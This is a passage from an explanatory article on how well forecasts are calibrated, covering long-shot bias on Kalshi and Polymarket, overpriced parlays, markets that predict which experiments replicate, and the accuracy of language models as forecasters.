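Buyers spent $274 million on long shots, so a 19.3% loss is about $53 million. But the interval runs from a loss of about $129 million to a gain of $23 million. A single election can decide millions of trades, so Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe allowed for dependence between purchases on the same event. Much of the money was in relatively few events, which makes the interval wide despite more than 100 million purchases.

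The results also vary by subject.

| Category | Return below 10 cents, each question equal | Return below 10 cents, each dollar equal |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency | −15% | −13% |
| Politics | −16% | −46% |
| Sports | +2% | +18% |
| Finance | −3% | −72% |
| Weather | −25% | +25% |

The evidence of overpriced long shots is strongest for cryptocurrency and politics, where all four intervals exclude zero. For weather, one interval is entirely above zero and the other entirely below, so neither estimate alone describes the market. The dollar-weighted interval for sports runs from −75% to +111%, so the apparent profit could easily be due to chance.

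Errors also occurred at prices away from the extremes. With each question weighted equally, the largest losses outside the cheapest contracts were at around 20 to 25 cents, and the largest gains were at around 60 cents. Traders at every level of experience lost money on long shots, as did traders in markets without reported fees, so neither inexperience nor fees can fully explain the losses. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), which compares Kalshi and Polymarket, warns against assuming any single cause without evidence from the market in question.

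#### Prices near the end, and combined bets

Bias can also change over the life of a contract. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (Moshrefi, 2026) analysed 23 million Kalshi sports trades and found good calibration in the middle of a contract's life but large errors close to expiry. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) suggests that bias may change because the balance between private information and noise changes as news arrives. A tester who combines all the prices could miss these changes.

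Moshrefi also found that parlays, which pay only if several bets all win, cost too much. If two teams in separate, independent games each have a 50% chance of winning, a parlay that pays $1 if both win should cost 25 cents. Kalshi's parlays across different games cost more than the individual prices implied, and the excess grew with the number of games. This held even when the individual prices were well calibrated.

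### Forecasting which experiments will replicate

Several projects have repeated published experiments and let researchers bet on which results would hold up. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) combined four of these projects, which covered 103 findings. The market price was on the correct side of 50% for 73% of the findings, so the traders had useful information.

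The totals were less accurate. The next table covers three of the projects, with approximate expected counts from the average market price.

| Project | Studies | Expected to replicate | Replicated | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology, 2015 | 41 | 22.6 | 16 | −2.1 |
| Economics, 2016 | 18 | 13.5 | 11 | −1.4 |
| Social science in *Nature* and *Science*, 2018 | 21 | 13.3 | 13 | −0.1 |
| Total | 80 | 49.4 | 40 | −2.2 |

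Overall, the traders overestimated how many of the 80 studies would replicate by about nine. The true z-scores are a little further from zero than the ones given here, which use the average price. The evidence is still moderate because each project applied the same rules to all its studies, so a strict definition of success or samples that were too small could have lowered every study's chance of replicating at once.

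In the third project, the predicted and observed counts matched almost exactly. Traders may have learned from the earlier failures, or the project's much larger samples may have made real effects easier to confirm, but 21 studies are too few to tell.

### Language models as forecasters

In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) asked twelve language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, for forecasts on 31 yes-or-no questions from a tournament in late 2023. The forecasts averaged about 57%, so the expected count was nearly 18 events, but only 14 happened. The researchers concluded that the models' forecasts were biased towards yes.

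The count check gives a z-score of about −1.4, so chance could explain the gap. Adding more models would not help, because the models' many hundreds of forecasts were all about the same 31 events. The models' combined Brier score was 0.20, close to the 0.19 of a crowd of 925 people on the same questions.

In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested a system on a larger set of 914 questions. The system used versions of GPT-4 and searched for news before each forecast. When they grouped the forecasts by probability, the system was about as well calibrated as the human crowd. The crowd still had a better Brier score (0.149 compared with 0.179), so the crowd's main advantage was in discrimination. The system tended to hedge on questions where the crowd was nearly certain.

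AI companies have long since replaced these models. Their results say little about the calibration of the models available in late 2026.

### Where the errors lay

| Forecasts | Main error | Could chance or a common cause explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| ExxonMobil wells | None detectable overall, too low for prospects with seismic indicators | Not known for the seismic group, without its counts |
| Mexican wells | Overall level too low | Chance alone no, shared geology or definitions perhaps in part |
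| Kalshi contracts | Low prices too high, high prices slightly too low | Unlikely, since many types of market show it |
| Polymarket contracts | Long shots too expensive in some categories | Unlikely for cryptocurrency and politics, quite possible for sports |
| Replication markets | Overall level too high | Possibly, since each project used common rules |
| Twelve language models | None detectable | Yes, with only 31 questions |

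An error in the overall level of the forecasts is the easiest to correct. Multiplying the odds of every Mexican forecast by about 2.7 would bring the expected count to 46. In the three largest bands, the average forecast would rise from 17% to about 36%, from 30% to about 54%, and from 53% to about 75%. The success rates in those bands were 50%, 52% and 72%. The companies would still need to test this correction on new wells.

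No such correction would work for Kalshi, where low prices need to fall and high prices need to rise. On Polymarket, a correction that improves prices in politics markets could make sports prices less accurate.
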